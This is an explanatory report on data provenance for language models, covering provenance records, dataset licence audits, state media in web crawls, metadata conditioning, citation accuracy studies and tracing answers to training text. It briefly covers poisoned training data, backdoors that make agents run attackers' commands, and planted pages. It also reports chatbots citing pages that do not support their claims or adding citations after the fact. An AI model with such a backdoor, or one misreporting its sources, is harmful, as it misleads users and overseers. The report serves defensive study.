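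A fixed ranking of sources also doesn't account for subject matter. The same team cites a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible about atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Official sources are a sensible default for a date of birth or a rainfall record, but a much weaker one when an institution reports on its own mistakes.

Asking a model to rate each document would avoid a fixed ranking, but it made little difference in the one small test of this approach. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split a model's answer into separate claims and checked each against every retrieved document. If some documents supported a claim and others contradicted it, they told the model about the conflict and asked it to answer again. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's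 open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When a model rated the documents' trustworthiness beforehand, accuracy rose to 85.19%, a further gain of about one correct answer out of roughly 800. They tried this on only one model, and a better rating method might achieve more.

Pointing out conflicts worked better, although part of the gain came from asking the model to pay attention to the evidence. Across four models, it corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers in which Liu and colleagues had found a conflict, and made fewer than 4% of the right answers wrong. In one of those cases, the model had correctly answered that importing and selling gum are illegal in Singapore but chewing it is not. After the team pointed out the conflict, the model switched to the wrong answer, citing four "authoritative documents" which stated that chewing gum is an offence.

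## Recording where training text came from

A model can take a source into account only if it receives information about that source. Search software usually supplies a web address with each passage. Ordinary pretraining supplies nothing about the source, and by that stage the developer has often lost most of this information too. Developers therefore need to record where a page or recording came from when they first collect it, because this is much harder to reconstruct later.

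### A record for one podcast

A useful record includes the text's address, capture date, author or publisher, and licence. It lists every processing step, with a checksum for each version, and shows whether a person or a machine wrote or transcribed the words. The record below is for an invented podcast episode in which a gardener tells the host that hail falls only in winter.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
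| Address | Full addresses of the episode page and the audio file |
| Dates | Published March 3, 2025; captured June 9, 2025 |
| Speakers and publisher | The host and the gardener, both by name; a local radio station |
| Licence | Free reuse of the audio with credit; none stated for the transcript |
| Checksums | One each for the audio, the first transcript and the final text |
| Origin of the words | Two people spoke; Whisper large v3 transcribed; nobody corrected the result |
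| Processing | A program cut silences and adverts; a language model, listed with its version, added punctuation |
| Accuracy | Word error rate of 7% in a ten-minute sample |
| Copies | The same transcript on two other sites |

A developer can see from this record that the claim about hail comes from a gardener and not a weather service, and that the two copies add no evidence. The record doesn't show that the gardener is wrong. If Whisper large v3 turns out to have a fault, the developer can find every transcript it made and go back to the audio. Without the entry on where the words came from, the final text could be mistaken for an article that somebody wrote.

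### Where the information disappears

Most of this information disappears during routine processing, without anybody deciding to delete it.

| Step | What usually disappears |
|---|---|
| Transcription | The speakers' names, their tone, and the fact that a machine chose the words |
| Text extraction | The author, the publication date, and notices such as "satire" |
| Removal of duplicates | The addresses of the deleted copies, sometimes including the original's |
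| Merging of datasets | Licences and the names of the earlier collections |
| Rewriting by a model | The original wording and the number of sources behind it |
| Pretraining | The address and anything else stored beside the text |

Some of this loss is avoidable. FineWeb-Edu, for example, keeps each document's address and quality score with its text. Addresses also take up little space. At about 100 characters each, those of the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates would take up roughly one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why developers neglect these records. Attributing data at this scale takes a lot of work, and a list of sources can attract copyright claims.

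When developers rewrite or merge texts, they need to record more than the source addresses. If a model turns three web pages into one exercise, the record has to list all three pages, the model and its instructions. If a program corrects a transcript, the developer has to keep the earlier version, or nobody can tell later whether a word such as "not" came from the speaker or the program.

### Audits of public datasets

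The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of volunteer researchers who trace datasets back to their origins. In their 2023 audit, Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers use for post-training. On popular hosting sites, 72% of the datasets had no stated licence. The team searched papers, websites and code repositories, and reduced the share without a known licence to 30%. More than half of the missing licences therefore existed but were not listed on the hosting sites.

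Stated licences were often wrong too. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, 66% of the licences the team checked were listed in the wrong category of permitted use, often one that was too permissive. The audit also cites WizardCoder, a model whose developers allowed commercial use although its training data came from OpenAI's models, whose terms restricted such use.

In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the audit to almost 4,000 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. They also checked the terms of the websites and models that had supplied the content. In the table, content is measured in tokens for text and in hours for speech and video.

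| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Datasets with no documented licence | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Content under a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction at a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

The gap between the last two rows arises when people repackage a dataset under a new licence and leave out the original terms. For text, the restrictions often come from OpenAI and other companies that forbid customers from using model output to build competing models. For speech and video, they often come from websites. YouTube supplied 69% of the speech data and 71% of the video data, and its terms prohibit outsiders from crawling the site. Longpre and colleagues do not address whether courts would enforce all these terms, which is an open question.

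The audits show how often basic information is lost when datasets are copied, although a licence is no evidence that a text is true. A team that drops the legal terms has probably dropped other notes too, such as a warning that a machine made the transcripts. In the 2024 audit, 15% of the machine-written text datasets named "ChatGPT" as their source but gave no version, so a developer who learned of a fault in one version could not tell which of these datasets to remove.

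### Finding state media by address

When a dataset records the web address of each page, outsiders can check what it contains. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used these addresses to extract 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They started with State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control news outlets. A language model suggested web addresses for the outlets and people checked them, which produced a list of 1,183 addresses. The team then extracted every page whose domain matched the list.

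State media here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as RT, so the total does not measure propaganda. State media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each English crawl, but the share of those pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016 because the crawls included more pages from controlled outlets. In late 2024 the number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, probably because many had begun to block crawlers. Developers who respect those blocks therefore get a worse mix of sources.

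The team applied 2025 ratings to every year. This exaggerates the trend somewhat, because the rating of the body that runs Voice of America, an American state broadcaster, changed from independent to controlled in 2025. With 2022 ratings, the rise was from 33% to 82%.

State media made up a much larger share of pages in some smaller languages, such as Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). The Uyghur collection has only about 166,000 pages, so about 30,000 articles were enough to reach 17.8%. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. When the team counted each address once, the number of English articles fell from 79 million to 21 million, so the average article appeared almost four times.

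The articles also affected answers when models retrieved them. The team asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Reading state media made the models' English answers agree less with Wikipedia in eight of 16 tests and more in two, while reading Wikipedia made them agree more in seven of eight. That comparison favours Wikipedia, because the answers were also checked against it. In most tests, the models' answers also varied more between languages when each question drew only on state media from the country where its language is spoken.

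Matching domains finds only articles on the outlets' own sites, so it would have missed most of the scripted Chinese news in CulturaX.

Nobody outside the companies can run such a search on the training data of the leading commercial models. Anyone can download the parameters of 21 of the 23 model families that Stoltz and colleagues list, but parameters contain no list of sources. DFRLab could therefore only test whether Llama would complete an RT article.

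### Putting the source in front of the text

Developers can also use the record during training. In metadata conditioning, they place a label such as a site's name in front of each document. If M is the label and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the first tokens of the document, the model learns by reducing this error:

error = −[log P(x₁ | M) + log P(x₂ | M, x₁) + log P(x₃ | M, x₁, x₂) + …]

Ordinary training uses the same formula without M. Training with labels usually ignores errors in predicting the label, so the model isn't trained to predict addresses. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model trained on text labelled by content type, language, domain and source. Its developers counted errors in predicting the labels at first, then stopped in a later stage.

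Gao and colleagues found that both site names and topic labels helped, while *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that only web addresses did. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, largely resolved this conflict by testing broad and detailed versions of the same labels. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and averaged their scores on nine tests.

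| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded to a whole number | 46.6 |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3 |

Only detailed labels helped. The gain was only one point, but models given web addresses or detailed quality scores matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens. Using both labels together brought no further gain. Part of the benefit of an address may come from its ending, which often summarises the text, rather than from identifying the publisher.

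The gain also depends on the prompt. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, when each prompt included five solved examples, the model trained with addresses scored 47.8, against 46.7 for ordinary training. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Higuchi and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* and found that labels can do harm. A model that always receives a label in training learns less about inferring the kind of text from the text itself, and a short prompt contains few clues. Many questions to chatbots are short, but none of these teams tested a finished chatbot.

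The method is also sensitive to details. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* did not reproduce the improvement with Gao and colleagues' schedule, which removes the labels for the last tenth of training. The two studies used different data and tests, and Gao and colleagues had run each experiment only once.

Labels may be most useful where the right answer depends on the source. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent gain from geographic labels on news text. The web address probably carried most of the information, since it can identify both the country and the outlet. Publication dates might help a model distinguish between answers about who was president in different years, but the paper proposes that test without running it.

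### Whether labels teach a model whom to trust

Labels may help a model learn faster without making it favour claims from better sources. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested whether a label helps a model pick out useful text. They trained a model on made-up biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge it stored per parameter. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people who appeared less than once on average, so the model had almost no chance of learning about them.

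With junk present, the model stored about a twentieth of the useful knowledge it stored without junk. That rose to about half when a special token marked the useful biographies, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. The junk biographies were no less accurate than the useful ones, so the model had learned which documents were worth memorising rather than which were true.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns to rely more on sources that have been reliable. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on definitions, such as that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and on questions about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers to the questions, while those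 with the second never did. The team then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, without any questions about them. The model made more use of the new definitions that had the reliable tag.

The effect was small and first became noticeable in a model with one billion parameters. On one test, definitions with a new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, which the team could not explain. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. The model learned to repeat descriptions from the outlet that other training examples had supported more often.

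These experiments show that a model can learn which sources are reliable if the training text contains enough evidence. Neither experiment used real web addresses. When trained on a web crawl, a model might learn to trust a state broadcaster because hundreds of sites repeat its stories. Source labels could also help an attacker who gets a false sentence into a site with a good record, such as Wikipedia. Models also respond to the wording of an address. Gao and colleagues improved scores on common-knowledge questions by putting the name of a made-up quiz site in front of them.

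Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, taught a model to name the document it had learned a fact from. They added an identifier to each of 100,000 artificial documents and continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the labelled text. Then they trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the identifier with each answer, and tested it on the other half. When the model's answer was right, the first identifier it gave was also right 47% of the time.

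Training a model to name the document a fact came from worked when the document's identifier followed every sentence, but this increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An identifier at the start or end of the document worked only if the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before naming it. In these tests each fact appeared in only one document, whereas a fact on the web may appear in thousands. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting the method to sources known to be reliable, which would reduce the extra text and the harm to prediction but leave less reliable sources untraceable.

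### Signed records and plain text

A record is useful only if nobody has falsified it. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, protects records with digital signatures. A camera or editing program saves a record of who made a file, when, and with what tools, and adds a checksum of the contents. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record is intact and still belongs to the file.

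The method suits photographs, audio and video because these files have room for a record, which plain text lacks. If someone copies three paragraphs from a signed document into a forum, the copy has no signature. Invisible characters can carry a record within the text, but programs that clean text for training may delete them. Extraction and rewriting also change the text, so the old signature no longer matches. A developer could still use a podcast's signature to check the audio behind a transcript, but the signature would not reveal the speech recogniser's mistakes.

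A valid signature also proves only who signed. The hacker who falsely reported explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's account might have been able to sign the message too, if the agency's system had signed posts automatically.

### Official guidance and disclosure laws

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on AI data security. The agencies recommend using reliable sources, checking files with checksums, and tracking provenance in a signed log that nobody can alter unnoticed. They also warn about expired domains and edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot, the attacks that Carlini and colleagues had described. The guidance is voluntary, and a signed log will still be wrong if the developer first enters wrong information.

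The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while developers of older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission can enforce the duty with fines from August 2, 2026. The official form covers the main datasets, the use of crawlers, user data and machine-written text, and measures to respect copyright. Developers report the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

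Developers also have to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. The list could show whether a large propaganda site was in the crawl, but not which of its pages survived filtering or whether small sites held copies. Hugging Face has published a summary for its small model SmolLM3, and the Swiss developers of Apertus have published one for their model. Both models already had unusually open training data, so their summaries add little.

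California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must describe their datasets in general terms, including the sources or owners, the period of collection, any cleaning, and whether they used machine-written data. These items resemble those in the podcast record, but they describe whole collections instead of single documents. The AI company xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law.

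OpenAI and Anthropic have published short statements under the California law. They describe broad kinds of sources, such as public web pages, licensed data and material from users, but do not list individual sites, so readers cannot use them to count state-media articles or find out whether a particular podcast was in the training data.

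## Tracing an answer back to its source

When a chatbot says that hail falls only in winter, a reader may want to know which page the model read while answering and which training text it learned the claim from. Citations are supposed to identify the page, but an ordinary model keeps no record that would identify the training text.

### How a model comes to cite a page

Search software usually numbers the passages it puts in the model's context. The model writes a number after a sentence, as it would write any other token, and the software turns the number into a link. Nothing guarantees that the number is right. Other systems write the answer first and then search for a page to support it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that citations added afterwards cannot reflect how the model reached its answer.

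A model can also produce a web address from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. At most about 5% of the cited addresses came from outside the search results.

### Journalists check the sources

One of the largest tests of citations in news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of four chatbots the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. They told the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Their journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

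| Chatbot | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Gemini raises the average a great deal, since the sourcing figure for the other three together is about 18%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or unverifiable. It typically named a source, for example "according to Radio France", and then linked to another outlet or to nothing. The report suggests that the request to use a particular broadcaster may have caused this. Few ordinary users make such a request, so Gemini may do better in normal use. The journalists were also judging the use of their own employers' work, which they know well but have an interest in protecting.

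The BBC had run a similar test on its own a few months earlier and found at least one significant problem in 51% of answers. In the BBC's portion of the new answers, that figure fell to 37%. The EBU does not appear to have published a repeat in 2026, and the companies have since replaced their models.

In the journalists' examples, citations failed in different ways. Some links led to pages that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such links to its site would think it had quietly deleted articles. Other links led to real pages that did not contain the claim. For example, ChatGPT gave detailed figures on Chinese exports, but many of them appeared in neither of its two sources.

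A citation may also lead to a secondhand account instead of the original. Several broadcasters complained about links to Reddit threads that summarised news articles. Gemini attributed one claim about Elon Musk to Wikipedia, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article.

Finally, a chatbot can accurately cite a page that is wrong or was never meant seriously. Perplexity used a satirical column as a source on why people dislike Tesla, without saying that it was satire. Pages planted for search systems are another example. They contain the false claim, so checking that the page supports the chatbot's sentence won't expose them.

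### Sentence by sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) automated the check for reports by research agents. Their program paired each sentence with its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. They tested 14 models, including these five.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
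|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too low. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences without links, although the model may have meant it only for the last one. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much higher figures on another benchmark, from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found only 40% to 68% for three AI search engines. Because these percentages depend heavily on each test's rules, the gap between the last two columns is more informative.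 It shows that a reader who opens a link and sees the right subject has not yet checked the claim.

More searching seems to make citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A report based on two calls probably contains few citations, so the starting figures are uncertain, but GPT-5.4's share also fell from 46% at a limit of 10 calls to 17% at 150.

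Citations also leave out much of what a model has read. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 web addresses per request, while its answers cited about four. The team split answers into single claims and looked for support for each. The link next to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15% had no support in any of the pages, and these claims were the least accurate.

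A planted page could shape an answer without appearing in its list of sources. But an uncited page that agrees with a claim is not necessarily where the model got it, and only the company's own log of the search would show that the model had received the page.

### Whether the model used the page it cites

A model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, state it, and then cite any page that mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation may be correct, but the answer did not come from the cited page.

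Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different source for the same answer. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, read five passages and correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger article was still among the five.

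To find out how often the copied words caused such a change, they subtracted the rate without them:

effect = P(cites the altered passage | words added) − P(cites the same passage | no words added)

On one set of questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims with the added words and for none without them, an effect of 14%. The effect was 13% across three sets based on Wikipedia (145 of 1,123 claims) and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three research agents built from the same model, with extra training that rewarded correct answers, did no better.

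Wallat and colleagues, who used a larger model and no such subtraction, earlier reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan show that the subtraction can matter a lot. In one version of their test, the raw rate was 79% to 90% only because they had picked passages that the answer already cited for something else. But their own figures may understate the whole problem, because a citation that stays in place can also be post-rationalised.

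If a model answers from memory and adds a citation afterwards, blocking the cited page will not stop the false answer. The model will still repeat the claim and may cite another page for it.

### Matching an answer to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a model's training data for the exact words of its answer to find where the model could have learned a claim. The tool works on the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data. For one OLMo 2 model, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

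Suppose the model writes "Most gardeners know that hail falls only in winter", and a forum comment in the training data contains the last five words.

1. The program starts at each word of the answer and finds the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the training data. Starting at "hail", it finds "hail falls only in winter". Starting at "falls", it finds four words, which it drops because they lie inside the longer run.
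2. It keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words, especially rare ones, they share with the question and the answer.

The first step is fast because the tool has an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. It can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary, in about 40 steps. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds.

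For the second step, the program multiplies together how common each token is. With invented frequencies, and each word counted as one token, "hail falls only in winter" might give:

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻¹⁹

A stock phrase of the same length, "at the end of the", might give:

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The program would keep the phrase about hail and probably drop the other. Choosing simply by length gave less relevant documents.

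In a real example, the model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found the same words in at least ten documents, and users could open one and see its web address. Often only pieces of an answer match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows an answer about the singer Celine Dion that breaks into runs of words such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and each run may come from different documents.

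A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. The model may have learned the claim from other pages that word it differently. The matching document may not support the claim either. For example, "It is a myth that hail falls only in winter" contains the words "hail falls only in winter". GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the top-ranked document relevant to the answer in 63% of cases.

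Exact matching also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on computer code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each renamed variable broke the code into short pieces that many documents share.

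The method needs the full training data, so outsiders can't use it on the leading commercial models and have to use completion tests like DFRLab's instead.

### Estimating influence

A direct way to define a document's influence is to compare two models, one trained with the document and one without it:

influence = −log P(answer | trained without it) + log P(answer | trained with it)

If the model gives "winter" a probability of 40% after training on the forum comment and 10% without it, the influence is log(0.4 / 0.1), or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A document with no effect scores 0. Unlike matching, influence measures cause, and it doesn't require the document and the answer to share any words. But calculating it exactly for every document in OLMo 2's training data would require training 3.2 billion more models.

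Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They use gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on a text. If the changes that make the comment more probable also make the answer more probable, the comment gets a high score. The calculation is still enormous with billions of parameters and documents, and Liu and colleagues consider it impractical for training sets of trillions of tokens. A developer could search for a few thousand candidates and score only those, but the search might miss the real cause.

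The estimates are also hard to check. *TRAK* (2023) describes a common test in which researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts and note which facts it gets right only afterwards. A tracing method scores well if it finds the abstracts that state those facts. However, an abstract can state a fact without being where the model learned it, so the test partly rewards finding similar text.

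Copies also make a source harder to trace. If somebody has posted a false comment two hundred times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy's influence is near zero even though the model learned the claim from all of them together. The developer has to test the copies as a group. Training two small models, one with the group and one without it, would give the clearest evidence, although a larger model might respond differently.

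### Repairing the model

When a system gives a false answer, the developer can first repeat the question with search turned off. If the claim disappears, the search log should contain the page it came from. If the claim remains, the model probably learned it in training.

The developer can then search the training data for the claim in several wordings and check what else the same account or site contributed. Deleting all of this protects the next model but doesn't change the current one. For a false comment about hail, deletion is probably enough, with the current model using search to find an accurate page in the meantime.

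A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's commands is more urgent, and the developer may have to withdraw the model. Training again without the poison is the most reliable repair, provided that the search found all of it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they might hope to restart from one made before the first poisoned document. If n poisoned documents are at random positions, the first comes on average this far through the training:

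1 / (n + 1)

A single document comes halfway through training on average, so a restart would save about half the work. With 250 documents, the first comes after 0.4% of training, so the developer has to repeat nearly everything.

Unlearning takes less computation than retraining, but it often hides knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who has the poisoned documents can find in them the trigger or the exact claim to test for. The tests also need to include rewordings, other languages and indirect questions, because a model may keep only part of a false story, as one did after training on the bushfire posts. If the claim returns after a little further training, the developer still has to retrain the model.

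### Going back to the recording

When the source is a transcript, tracing an answer back also means checking that the transcript is accurate. In one answer, Gemini added "no, no" to a quotation from a Radio France comedy segment, and the EBU and BBC report exposed the change by comparing the quotation with the broadcaster's transcript. If a speech recogniser had added those words to the transcript, the comparison would not have revealed the error.

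Somebody therefore has to listen to the recording. Time codes in the transcript make this quick. Without them, the checker can estimate the place from the word count. At 150 words a minute, the 3,000th word comes about 20 minutes in. If the gardener on the podcast actually said that hail "rarely" falls in winter, the speech recogniser made the mistake, and its other transcripts need checking too. If the station has deleted the audio and nobody kept a copy, there may be no way to find out what the gardener said.
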